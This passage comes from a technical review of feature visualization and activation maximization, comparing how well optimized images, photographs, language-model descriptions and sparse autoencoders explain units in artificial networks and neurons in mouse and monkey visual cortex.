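where s_vis, s_diff and s_same are the average similarities for the pairs with a visualization, the pairs from different classes and the pairs from the same class. Suppose that two cat photographs correlate at 0.30 in some layer, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.20, and a cat photograph and a "cat" visualization at 0.21. The score is then 0.1, meaning that the visualization is only a tenth of the way from an unrelated image to a real cat.

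The score stayed near zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, a cat photograph caused activity about as similar to that caused by a photograph of a flower or a pizza as to that caused by a "cat" visualization. The score rose only in the last third. Some rise towards the end is unavoidable, because the search optimized each visualization to activate a unit in the final layer.

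A difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can have different colours and textures from a photograph and still show a cat. The difference in the middle layers is the problem. Olah and his co-authors describe these layers as responding to patterns and parts of objects, so a visualization that contained the cat parts the network uses on photographs should have scored well there. A test that measured only the final response, as a recording from a single neuron does, would have missed the difference.

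Geirhos and colleagues used two other sets of photographs to test whether visualizations are processed differently from photographs only because they are unlike the training data. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes. In both sets, two photographs of the same class were processed much more alike than a visualization and an ImageNet photograph of its class, except in the last few layers. So an ordinary change of photographs does not produce the effect. Visualizations may be so much further from ImageNet photographs than NINCO is that distance alone explains the result, but that would hardly justify the method.

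The choice of similarity measure did not matter much, since two other measures gave the same pattern. The scaling could be fragile where s_same and s_diff are almost equal, because a small error in any of the three averages changes the score a lot. The team excluded the few layers where the gap was below 0.01, but a slightly larger gap still leaves a noisy score. They also tested only one network, one visualization method and units in the last layer. A unit in an early layer depends on far fewer steps, so its visualization has less opportunity to take a different route.

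Passing the check would not prove that a visualization is right. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always showed cows on grass. The layers would process a realistic visualization of a cow on grass much as they process the photographs, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What the best image can't determine

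Geirhos and colleagues also ask when a visualization is guaranteed to help. They treat a unit as a function f that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activity between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect search that finds the images with the highest and lowest activity. A person is given those two images and their activities, and can use any rule to predict f(x) for a new image x.

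Even without understanding the unit, the person can guess halfway between the highest and lowest activity and never be wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better if all we know is that f is a neural network. For every unit and every rule, there is another neural network unit with the same best and worst images, and the same activities for those images, on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some image. The second theorem states that the person can't even be sure of correctly predicting whether a new image's activity is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

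Two units that receive only two pixels illustrate the argument:

A(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1

B(x) = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

For both units, the best image is (1, 0), with an activity of 1, and the worst is (0, 1), with an activity of 0, so their visualizations are identical. But A depends almost entirely on the first pixel and B almost entirely on the second. For the all-white image (1, 1), A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.1. Anyone who has seen only the visualizations must make the same prediction for both units, which will be off by at least 0.4 for one of them.

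Geirhos and colleagues checked how much more one would have to know about the unit before a visualization became reliable.

| What is known about the unit | Can a visualization guarantee good predictions? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its average error | No |
| Its activity only rises, or only falls, as pixels get brighter | No |
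| It is linear on each of several regions of the image space | No |
| It is convex (its graph never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No |
| Its activity changes by at most a known rate as the image changes | Only if the rate is small, and then only for whether the activity is nearer the maximum or the minimum |
| It is linear plus a constant, with two or more inputs | No |
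| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

The theorem's negative result for linear units depends on how it limits the images. It caps each pixel separately, so the best image sets every pixel to 0 or 1 and reveals only the sign of each weight. If the search instead limits the norm of the image, as in much of the work on neurons, the best image for a linear unit is a scaled copy of its filter. The two activities then supply the missing scale and the constant, so one can predict the response to any image exactly. For nonlinear units, the peak reveals little about the rest of the function under either limit.

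The theorem is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee but does not show that visualizations usually mislead people about units in trained networks. Every unit has a misleading partner, but such partners may be rare among the networks that training actually produces. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens. They also set a demanding standard, since few people expect one picture to predict a unit's response to every possible image, including noise. The theorem also applies to the set of photographs that activate a unit most, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ at nearby points.

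If simple functions are easier to understand from their peak, people should better understand units that behave more linearly. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using data from an experiment with human participants. They measured how much the gradient turned between the first steps of the search, since a linear unit's gradient would not turn at all. People tended to understand a unit less well the more its gradient turned (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, the distance of the whole search path from a straight line, showed no relation to understanding (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

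### Can people predict a unit's response from its visualization?

An image can be useful without a guarantee, so experiments can test how much visualizations help people in practice. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, gave participants a prediction task. For each unit of Inception-V1, they showed nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least. The references were either feature visualizations made with the 2017 method or photographs. Between the two sets were two new photographs, one near the top of the unit's range and one near the bottom. Participants had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

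Their first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 units. It also varied how many reference images the participants saw.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) more directly tested the claim that optimization isolates causes. If it does, people who see a visualization should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes a unit's activity. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a plain square patch. They placed one patch where it lowered the unit's activity most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants saw nine strongly activating reference images and chose the copy that still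 activated the unit more.

They recruited 323 crowd workers and analysed data from 50 in each of five conditions. Four groups each saw a different type of reference image: visualizations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The fifth group saw no references.

| Experiment | Synthetic references | Natural references | No references |
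|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment, nine best and nine worst images | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Second experiment, one best image | 64% | 73% | not tested |
| Second experiment, nine best and nine worst images | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), covered photographs | 67% | 66 to 67% | 60% |

The first experiment shows that visualizations carry information about a unit, since participants without references did little better than guessing. But participants made more than twice as many mistakes with visualizations as with photographs (18% against 8%). When they answered correctly, they also took on average 3.7 seconds longer with visualizations and were less confident. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

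Experts interpreted the visualizations no better than lay participants, so a lack of training does not seem to explain the poor results. The random choice of units, which may have included many that nobody could understand, does not seem to explain them either. Accuracy was only slightly higher, and not significantly so, for units that researchers had hand-picked because their visualizations looked clear. Participants' impressions varied widely, with some visualizations seeming intuitive and others matching no concept they knew.

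A fairer objection is that the test images were photographs, which gave the photographic references an advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability research mainly aims to explain how units behave on natural inputs, and that supporters of feature visualization had claimed it would show this more precisely. The reply is reasonable for that purpose, but none of these experiments included unusual images, such as drawings or artificial patterns, so they leave open whether visualizations would predict responses to such images better than photographs would.

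The result with covered photographs is stronger evidence against the claim about causes. Visualizations raised accuracy by only seven percentage points over no references, and using photographs as references helped just as much. Even simple rules that ignore the unit came close. Always choosing the copy whose main object remained visible was 63% accurate, as was always choosing the copy whose patch covered the area with less contrast. The two lead researchers, who designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort does not explain the low scores.

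This task is also limited, because a square patch of fixed size can't cover exactly the feature that matters. Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference image, and tended to be higher when the two patches had very different effects. It may therefore have been low partly because some pairs of patches had effects too similar for any reference image to make them easy to tell apart. But this should affect all the conditions, and the visualizations still had no advantage over the photographs in any of them.

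Both experiments used only Inception-V1, the network for which the visualization method had been tuned. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks, including much larger and more recent ones. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from over 1,900 crowd workers, and about 76,000 passed their quality checks. For every network, photographs helped people more than visualizations did, and accuracy with photographs was about 80%. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than Inception-V1, and visualizations tended to be less helpful for networks that classified images more accurately.

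Settings that suit GoogLeNet may not suit other networks, which would put visualizations at a disadvantage. The team therefore adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each network, so that the images activated their units to a comparable degree. They did not retune every other setting. Visualizations were noticeably more helpful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the other networks, though photographs still helped far more. In such a network, the search has fewer meaningless patterns to exploit.

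The team also used a slightly harder version of the task for two of the networks. In the standard version, the two test photographs were the most and least activating ones in the whole collection. In the harder version, they came from about the 99th and 1st percentiles of the unit's activity. These are still extreme images, but accuracy with visualizations fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. The team checked that the activity values formed one smooth distribution, so the harder photographs should involve the same unit behaviour. People had apparently learned to recognize the unit's few most extreme images without learning much about its response to the rest.

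The 82% accuracy in the first experiment is consistent with the theorem. Under the theorem, nobody can be sure whether an image is near the top or the bottom of a unit's range, but people can still be right about many particular units. Geirhos and colleagues explain that a person's way of reading visualizations may happen to suit the units that training produces, while a different unit with the same visualization would mislead that person. They know of no way to tell in advance which kind of unit a person is looking at.

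### Exploration, several images and natural examples

Supporters of feature visualization can reply that they never meant it as proof. Olah and colleagues called it one building block among several, and Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using it for exploration but not for confirmation. For example, a researcher who sees curved strokes in a visualization may suspect that the unit responds to curves, then test the idea on photographs with and without curves. A misleading visualization wastes some time but does not lead to a false conclusion, because the conclusion depends on the later test. The experiments give this use some support, since visualizations clearly helped people more than no references did. But if a visualization leaves out something the unit responds to, the researcher may never think to test it.

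Another reply is that a single image is an unfair test, because a unit can respond to several kinds of image. One method for producing varied images, used in the 2017 recipe, pushes the images for a unit apart. Another sorts the training photographs into groups and starts a search from the average of each group. Nguyen and colleagues point out that these methods add settings with no obvious correct value, such as how different two images should be and by what measure. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, going from one best image to nine best and nine worst raised accuracy from 64% to 72% with visualizations and from 73% to 91% with photographs. The extra images helped in both cases, but photographs' lead over visualizations grew.

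Some of that improvement came from the least activating images rather than from the variety of the most activating ones. Three participants stressed how much the least activating images had influenced their choices. This fits the theorem only loosely, because under the theorem even having both extremes is not enough for a guarantee.

The most common recommendation is to combine visualizations with photographs. In principle, photographs show what the unit responds to in practice, and a visualization could show which part of them matters. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 with five photographs and four visualizations, and accuracy was no better than with either alone. The test is inconclusive because the visualizations replaced some of the photographs instead of adding to them. It also used only the task with covered photographs, in which no kind of reference image helped much.

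Photographs can't simply replace visualizations either. They pass the layer-by-layer check because they are natural images, so passing it is no evidence that they describe the unit correctly. They also leave it unclear whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found them particularly uninformative for the early-layer features of a sparse autoencoder, which often respond to a single small patch of a photograph. It therefore shows the patches that activate each feature most instead of whole images, which removes some of the irrelevant content without generating an image by optimization.

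## Have interpretability methods been compared on real neurons?

Few studies have compared interpretability methods on real neurons, and those few cover only part of the question. To compare methods, an experimenter has to test images or descriptions made in different ways on the same neuron and record which work better. Most closed-loop experiments use a single method to learn about the cortex. Two studies by Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce compared methods on live neurons, one varying the search algorithm and the other the image generator. For newer methods, such as images guided by diffusion models, descriptions written by language models, and sparse autoencoders, the published comparisons ran inside models of the cortex.

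In a sense, Walker and colleagues compared two methods in 2019. They made MEIs by optimization and found masked patches by searching through photographs, and most of the mouse neurons responded more to the optimized image. Borowski and colleagues later gave people the same two kinds of image as references, and people predicted a unit's behaviour better from the photographs. These results are compatible, because how strongly an image excites a neuron shows how well the method found an exciting image, while people's predictions show how much they learned from it. Experiments on live neurons have nearly always measured excitation.

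### Two search algorithms on the same neurons

In *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, Wang and Ponce (2022) asked whether the genetic algorithm that guides XDream was a good choice. An experiment in an animal usually allows 1,000 to 3,000 image presentations, which take 20 to 40 minutes. That is too few to try changing each of the 4,096 numbers in the generator's code once, so the algorithm has to choose its images well.

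Because animal experiments are slow, the researchers first screened 12 algorithms on units of two artificial networks, adding noise to imitate the variability of neurons. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA) performed best. It samples codes around one central code, then moves the centre towards a weighted average of the highest-scoring samples, rather than mixing and mutating the best codes. In a second round on artificial units, CMA reached activations about two thirds higher than the genetic algorithm's. The advantage was 96% without noise and 46% at the highest noise level.

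They then compared a fast version of CMA with the genetic algorithm in two monkeys with electrodes in V1, V4 and IT. Both searches ran at the same time on the same site, with their images interleaved, so a change in the recording or in the animal's alertness would affect both. They excluded two of the 14 experiments because neither algorithm raised the firing rate. In the other 12, they expressed each site's firing rate as a share of the highest average rate evoked by any generation of CMA images. The last generation reached 91% of that level with CMA and 63% with the genetic algorithm, so CMA's result was 44% higher. CMA had led by roughly the same margin in the tests on artificial units.

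Wang and Ponce attribute CMA's success partly to steps that become finer as the search goes on. The central code grows longer over the generations, and a step of fixed length turns a long code less than a short one. For example, a step of length 3 at right angles to a code of length 3 turns it by 45 degrees, but the same step turns a code of length 30 by less than 6 degrees. In this generator, the direction of the code mainly sets the pattern and its length mainly sets the contrast, so the pattern changes a lot early in the search and only slightly near the end. Covariance adaptation, which gives CMA its name, does not explain the algorithm's success. It is supposed to stretch the cloud of codes along promising directions, but with 4,096 dimensions it adapts so slowly that the cloud stayed almost perfectly round.

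This also complicates the comparison, because longer codes produce images with more contrast, which usually excites visual neurons more. The methods Wang and Ponce describe don't equalize contrast between the two searches, so part of the 44% may come from higher contrast rather than better patterns. They also tuned CMA's settings for the task but ran the genetic algorithm with its published settings. A later variant, SphereCMA, keeps code length fixed, which would remove most of the contrast problem, but they tested it only on artificial units. There it beat the other versions of CMA when responses had no noise, but gained little or nothing over them when noise was added.

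The experiment is good evidence that, in the same recording time, CMA finds images that evoke stronger responses. It doesn't test whether researchers learn more about the neuron from such images. One way to test that would be to check which of the two final images better predicts the site's response to other pictures.

### Two image generators on the same neurons

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, kept the algorithm the same but compared two image generators with different priors. DeePSim, which they had also used in the 2022 experiments, produces textures and fragments that rarely look like whole objects. BigGAN produces realistic images of single objects. Its images are statistically much closer to real photographs, but DeePSim is more flexible. When the researchers used each generator to reproduce random photographs, DeePSim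 did it far more faithfully, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

Both searches again ran in parallel, with their images interleaved, and the researchers kept 154 of 170 paired sessions, all from two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its level in the first two rounds of images. The third area in the table is the posterior part of IT.

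| Area | Paired sessions | Successful with DeePSim (textures) | Successful with BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior IT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

In V1 and V4, the final DeePSim images also evoked significantly more activity than the final BigGAN images, even though BigGAN's starting images had evoked more. In posterior IT, the difference was not significant. BigGAN couldn't produce what the V1 cells respond to, so a researcher who used only BigGAN would have wrongly concluded that the search fails in V1.

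Before the recordings, the researchers ran the same comparison on artificial units. DeePSim did best in every layer they tested, including the last one, whose units represent object classes. That ranking held for V1 and V4 but not for posterior IT, so benchmarks on artificial units don't always transfer to neurons. They had transferred well in the comparison of algorithms, perhaps because an efficient search helps with almost any unit, while the right prior depends on what the unit or neuron responds to.

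Sometimes the two generators gave very different pictures for the same site. For one site in posterior IT, DeePSim's search ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN's with a bird-like creature on grass, and both evoked about the same firing rate. Someone who saw only the second picture might describe the site as a bird detector. Wang and Ponce argue that the site responds to a curved edge, which appears in both the brown surface and the bird's neck.

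Wang and Ponce tested this idea across sites. For each search, they estimated which parts of the image best explained the site's responses, then compared the resulting maps. Maps from the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, against 0.004 for maps from different sites. They also used an artificial network to measure how similar the two final images were. The average similarity was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites, a gap of about a fifth of the standard deviation. Both differences are statistically significant but small. These results support the idea of shared local features on average, but many sites could still respond to several unrelated things, which Wang and Ponce don't rule out.

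The comparison also depends on when the spikes are counted. The score for each image was the firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. In posterior IT neurons, textures evoked more activity at first and object images evoked more later. A shorter or later window might therefore have favoured one generator over the other.

### Diffusion-guided images, compared between models

Researchers can design images with a digital twin using plain gradient ascent or newer methods of imposing a prior. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) proposed one such newer method, energy guided diffusion (EGG), and compared it with gradient ascent on models of macaque V4.

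A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. At step t, the current image x_t is a mixture of a clean picture and noise, and the model estimates the noise, ε. The researchers use that estimate to guess the clean picture:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) ε) / √a_t

Here a_t is the share of the clean picture's variance that remains in the mixture at that step. They give x̂₀ to the twin, calculate the direction of change that would raise the chosen neuron's predicted response, and add it, multiplied by a weight λ, to the next noise-removing step. A larger λ favours a high predicted response over a natural appearance. The guess at a clean picture matters because the twin learned from clean photographs. Training a twin to judge half-noisy images would require recordings of an animal looking at them.

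The comparison used two kinds of twin. One was built on ResNet-50, like those Willeke and colleagues used in V4. The other learned its features from the neurons' responses alone and had an attention readout, which can read from a different point for each image. The researchers picked 90 model neurons at random from those that both twins predicted with a correlation of at least 0.5. They designed images on one set of networks and scored them on a separately trained set with either the same architecture or the other one. The table gives average predicted responses.

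| Images designed on | Scored by | Gradient ascent | EGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet twin | other ResNet twins | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| ResNet twin | attention twins | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention twin | other attention twins | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention twin | ResNet twins | 4.42 | 5.50 |

EGG did better in all four rows, significantly in all but the first. When images made with one architecture were tested on the other, the gain was 19% in one direction and 24% in the other. This is some reason to prefer EGG, because an image that excites two different kinds of network is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

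The choice of twin mattered more than the choice of method. When scored on ResNet twins, EGG images designed on a ResNet twin scored 11.76, while those designed for the same neurons on an attention twin scored 5.50. The attention twin's images usually kept the preferred feature but made it about 10% smaller. If the twins give such different best images for the same neurons, at least one twin must be wrong for many of them, and only recordings from the real neurons can show which.

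Pierzchlewicz and colleagues write that images which generalize better between architectures "are thus expected to drive real neurons equally well or better", but they did not test this by recording neurons' responses to EGG images. Their paper does include real neurons' responses to 48 MEIs that Willeke and colleagues had already made by gradient ascent, and to seven control photographs. The attention twin predicted those responses better than the ResNet twin did, but this compares two models of V4 and doesn't test EGG images.

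Speed is the advantage of EGG that doesn't depend on any neuron. EGG took 46 seconds per image on one graphics card, while gradient ascent took 219 seconds. The shorter time is useful in experiments like the one in V4, where every step had to fit into a single day.

### Descriptions in words, scored by a twin

After an image has been optimized for a neuron, a person still has to work out what the neuron responds to. Lad and colleagues had a language model do this, then tested its descriptions by generating images from them. They used the macaque V1 and V4 recordings from Franke, Karantzas and colleagues' study of dual-feature selectivity, along with digital twins of those neurons.

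For each neuron, the twin scored 1.2 million photographs, and the team selected the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that also accepts images, wrote a detailed caption for each of these. It then used the captions to write a short account of what excites the neuron and another of what suppresses it. Working from captions helps because such models are poor at comparing many images at once. Gemini turned each account into 15 prompts, and the text-to-image model Imagen 4.0 drew a picture from each prompt. Finally, a computer tried every picture at many rotations and with slight changes of position and size, and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response.

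The team counted an exciting description as successful if the predicted response to the neuron's best picture was above the 95th percentile of the neuron's responses to the 1.2 million photographs. For suppression, the response had to be below the 5th percentile, and the team attempted this only for neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress. For comparison, they put random photographs through the same search over rotation, position and size. The table also includes stricter thresholds at the 99th and 1st percentiles.

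| Neurons and direction | Number | Extreme 5%: from description | Extreme 5%: random photographs | Extreme 1%: from description | Extreme 1%: random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

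Every response in the table is a prediction, and the animal never saw the generated pictures. The same twin that picked the photographs for the description also scored the pictures made from it. If the twin wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to eyes, Gemini will describe eyes, Imagen will draw them and the twin will score them highly. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this and call a test on living neurons "an essential next step". They point to the experiment by Willeke and colleagues, in which similar twins predicted responses to designed images fairly well. That experiment covered only 55 neurons, chosen because the twin predicted their responses well.

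Lad and colleagues also left out neurons that the twins predicted poorly, with a correlation of 0.4 or less. This kept 84% of the neurons in V1 but only 52% in V4. The success rate among the V4 neurons they kept was 96.1%, so they succeeded for about half of all the V4 neurons recorded. The excluded neurons may be just as easy to describe, but these twins predict them too poorly to test this.

The comparison with random photographs also seems biased towards the descriptions. According to the published table, each neuron's score comes from its best generated picture, and there were 15 prompts. If the team had also drawn 15 random photographs per neuron, at least one would have passed the 95th percentile for about 54% of neurons, even without any rotation (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The reported figure for V4 is 8.8%, so the random photographs apparently had fewer chances to pass. This matters less at the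 stricter threshold, the 99th percentile, which at least one of 15 random photographs would pass for about 14% of neurons, far below the 84.4% for descriptions in V4. Searching over rotations would raise the 14% somewhat, but probably not enough to close the gap. For suppression in V1, however, the 56.6% is hardly better than the 54% expected by chance, and only the 47.8% at the stricter threshold suggests that the descriptions contain real information.

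A picture can also pass the 95th percentile while exciting the neuron much less than the photographs the description is meant to summarize. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above that threshold, and the description came from the top 15.

Lad and colleagues treat V1 as a positive control because its neurons' preferences are well known. They did not tell Gemini that the neurons came from V1 or what such neurons prefer, but its descriptions still mentioned oriented edges, stripe width and whether the pattern was light on dark or dark on light. This shows that captions can carry such low-level information. However, the instructions asked about orientation, scale and contrast polarity, so part of the vocabulary came from the prompt.

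The control also provides little evidence about individual neurons. The search tried every picture at rotations covering the full circle, because text-to-image models can't reliably draw stripes at an exact angle. A description that gives the wrong orientation could therefore still pass, since the search would rotate the picture until it fitted. A stricter control would compare the orientation in each description with the one measured from gratings, as Ponce and colleagues did for evolved images in V1.

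It is also unclear whether a description fits its own neuron better than other neurons. The comparison with random photographs doesn't settle this, because a clear, well-composed picture made from another neuron's description might also have scored highly. As indirect evidence, the team measured how similarly each pair of neurons responded to the original photographs and how similarly it responded to the generated pictures. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1, where 1 would be a perfect match. The descriptions therefore preserve some of the differences between neurons, especially in V4, but lose many.

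The tools in the procedure may also share biases from ImageNet. The photographs came from ImageNet, the V4 twin took its features from a network trained on ImageNet, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen overlap heavily with it. A feature common in ImageNet will be easy for these models to caption, draw and recognize, whether or not the neuron responds to it. Lad and colleagues suggest repeating the test with other kinds of images, such as scientific pictures or artworks, and with twins trained on different photographs.

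Because the study compared descriptions with random photographs, it doesn't show whether a language model describes neurons better than a person would, or better than an MEI does. The closest test of a description in living animals is still that of Ding and colleagues, who showed mice images built from two competing descriptions of the same V1 neurons. The same approach would work for descriptions from two interpretability methods. An experimenter could show an animal pictures for which the descriptions predict different responses, and see which description better predicted the neuron's actual responses.

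### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Sparse autoencoders have also been used in neuroscience. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) inserted one into POYO+, a transformer that works in the opposite direction from a digital twin, predicting what a mouse was seeing or doing from recorded activity in its visual cortex. POYO+ was trained on calcium imaging from 256 mice in the public Allen Brain Observatory dataset.

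The autoencoder rewrote a layer of 64 numbers near the end of the transformer as 192 features, with at most 20 active at once in the best version. The rewritten layer explained 88.5% of the variance of the original. When the mouse watched drifting stripes, the original transformer identified the direction and flicker speed correctly about 45% of the time, and accuracy stayed above 40% with the autoencoder. Guessing would give 12.5% for direction and 20% for flicker speed.

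Freeman and colleagues then compared two ways to read the same model, the new sparse features and the 64 original numbers. The median sparse feature responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker, compared with 90% for the original numbers. The features are clearly more selective, but a feature that responds to 40% of the conditions hardly represents a single thing. Setting the features linked to a particular property to zero also made the transformer worse at reporting that property, so the transformer does use them.

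None of this involved a new recording, and a simple one probably could not test it. A feature belongs to the transformer and can combine the activity of many neurons, so no single electrode measures it. The features' "receptive fields" are also indirect, because the researchers calculated them from the stimulus that the transformer predicted rather than the one shown to the mouse, and the transformer was wrong more than half the time. They reduced the problem by keeping only trials in which its confidence was fairly high.

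Freeman and colleagues also checked the features against cell type, using recordings from two types of inhibitory cell, Vip and Sst, that were identified by genetic labels in the mice. The transformer wasn't trained to report cell type, yet some features responded selectively to one type, while the layer's original numbers usually mixed the two. This is better evidence than the selectivity for stripes because the genetic labels come from the animals and not from the model. Still, it shows only that the features separate two known groups of recordings, and the original layer also contained enough information to tell them apart.

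*Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) is another paper on the same connection. To use the method on a single recorded neuron, one could apply a sparse autoencoder to a digital twin, find the features that drive the neuron's readout, make images of each feature and show them to the animal. A plain MEI for the same neuron would be a natural comparison.

The results of such a method depend on the twin it is applied to. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) trained eight twins on the same recordings from V1 of three mice moving freely in an arena. The twins differed only in the part that processes the image. The researchers examined them with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the stimulus from a network's internal activity. Twins that predicted the neurons better also tended to score better on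 the probes. For orientation, the correlation across the eight twins was 0.79.

In one of the clear exceptions, two twins predicted the neurons about equally well, with scores of 0.527 and 0.533, and a probe could detect a faint target almost equally well in both. But a probe that had to choose between eight orientations was right 77.6% of the time in one twin and 61.4% in the other. Researchers studying how V1 represents orientation could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which twin they used, and they couldn't tell from the prediction scores that there was a problem.

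Lima and colleagues also compared the twins' internal units with published measurements from mouse V1. In most of the twins, the units had moderate orientation selectivity and preferred broad stripes, which matched the measurements. This is reassuring about the twins in general but gives little help in choosing between them. It therefore makes sense to repeat any ranking of interpretability methods on several twins, and to begin animal experiments with the cases where the twins disagree.

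## What does a successful test on an animal prove?

If a designed image excites its neuron as strongly as predicted, the digital twin was right about that image. The recording gives little evidence about whether the image explains the neuron. In an artificial network, researchers apply activation maximization directly to the unit they want to understand, but in the cortex they apply it to the digital twin's model of the neuron, so the recording mainly tests that model's prediction.

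### The twin as a stand-in

A researcher who designs an image for a unit in Inception-V1 can check whether it works by running it through the network and measuring the unit's exact activity. Any conclusion the researcher draws from looking at the image, such as that the unit detects dog snouts, is still open to doubt.

For a neuron, an earlier step is also uncertain. The search uses the digital twin's gradient, so it finds an image that excites the model neuron, and the living neuron may respond quite differently. Walker and colleagues did the experiment partly because it was "not clear a priori" that synthesized images would affect the animal's neurons as predicted. A recording from the living neuron can resolve this doubt, but it doesn't check what the neuron detects. Someone who looks at an MEI and concludes that the neuron detects corners is making the same kind of inference as the person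 who saw dog snouts.

If a laboratory had a perfect twin, which matched the neuron's average response to every possible image, it could stop testing MEIs in the animal because it would already know the results. It would still have to work out what the neuron does, just as a researcher who knows every response of an artificial unit has to work out what the unit does. People in the experiments on Inception-V1 had reference images that were certain to activate the unit, yet they often failed to predict its behaviour. Lad and colleagues make the same point about neurons, that finding the images that drive a neuron does not reveal which features it encodes.

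The animal test still matters for the explanation, because if an image fails in the animal, a description based on it probably describes the digital twin rather than the neuron. Success is therefore necessary for trusting the image, but not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues say the same of their own check on feature visualizations.

### Five claims of increasing strength

People can draw at least five conclusions from a successful closed loop, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

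| Claim | What would support it | What experiments have found |
|---|---|---|
| The twin predicts the response to this image | A recorded response close to the predicted one | Good agreement for many selected neurons in mouse V1 and some in macaque V4 |
| The image excites the neuron more than the chosen controls do | A comparison in the same session, at equal contrast | True on average, but often undecided for a single neuron |
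| No other permitted image excites the neuron more | Repeated failures to find a better image | Not established, and false for some neurons |
| The image shows what the neuron encodes | Correct predictions about other images, derived from the description | Good evidence for some neurons in mouse V1, from additional experiments |
| The method gives correct descriptions in general | Success on unselected neurons, in several areas and with several twins | Not established |

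The order is not strictly logical. An image that drives the neuron to slightly below its peak response could still show what it encodes, and the best possible image could mislead every viewer about what the neuron encodes.

Walker and colleagues measured agreement between predicted and recorded responses by correlation, which ignores scale. A digital twin that predicted twice the true response to every image would have a perfect correlation. Correlation can show whether a twin tells effective images from ineffective ones, but it can't show whether an MEI falls short of its predicted response.

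The second claim depends on the controls. Walker and colleagues wanted to test whether their images produced "the strongest responses among all control stimuli", which is a modest and testable aim. Their paper's title refers to what excites neurons most, which is a claim about every possible image. The recordings support the claim about the controls much better than the claim about every possible image.

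### Why the image with the best prediction may not be the best image

A simple calculation shows how an image can easily beat its controls without being the best one. Suppose that a neuron's true responses to images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The twin's prediction is the true response plus an independent error, which also follows a bell curve and has a variance of 0.25. The predictions then have a variance of 1.25, of which the true responses contribute 1. For an image with a predicted response p, the expected true response is

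p × 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8p

If a researcher picks an image with a predicted response of 4, measured in standard deviations of the true responses above their mean, its expected true response is 3.2. The remaining 0.8 is prediction error, because choosing the image with the highest prediction tends to favor images whose predictions are too high.

A response of 3.2 is still very strong, since only about seven images in 10,000 evoke a stronger one. The chosen image would beat all of 20 random photographs about 99% of the time, but about three photographs in a collection of 5,000 would be expected to beat it. This example also assumes a very good twin, whose predictions correlate at 0.89 with the true responses. If the error variance were 1 instead of 0.25, the same prediction of 4 would give an expected response of only 2, and over 100 of the 5,000 photographs would evoke a stronger one.

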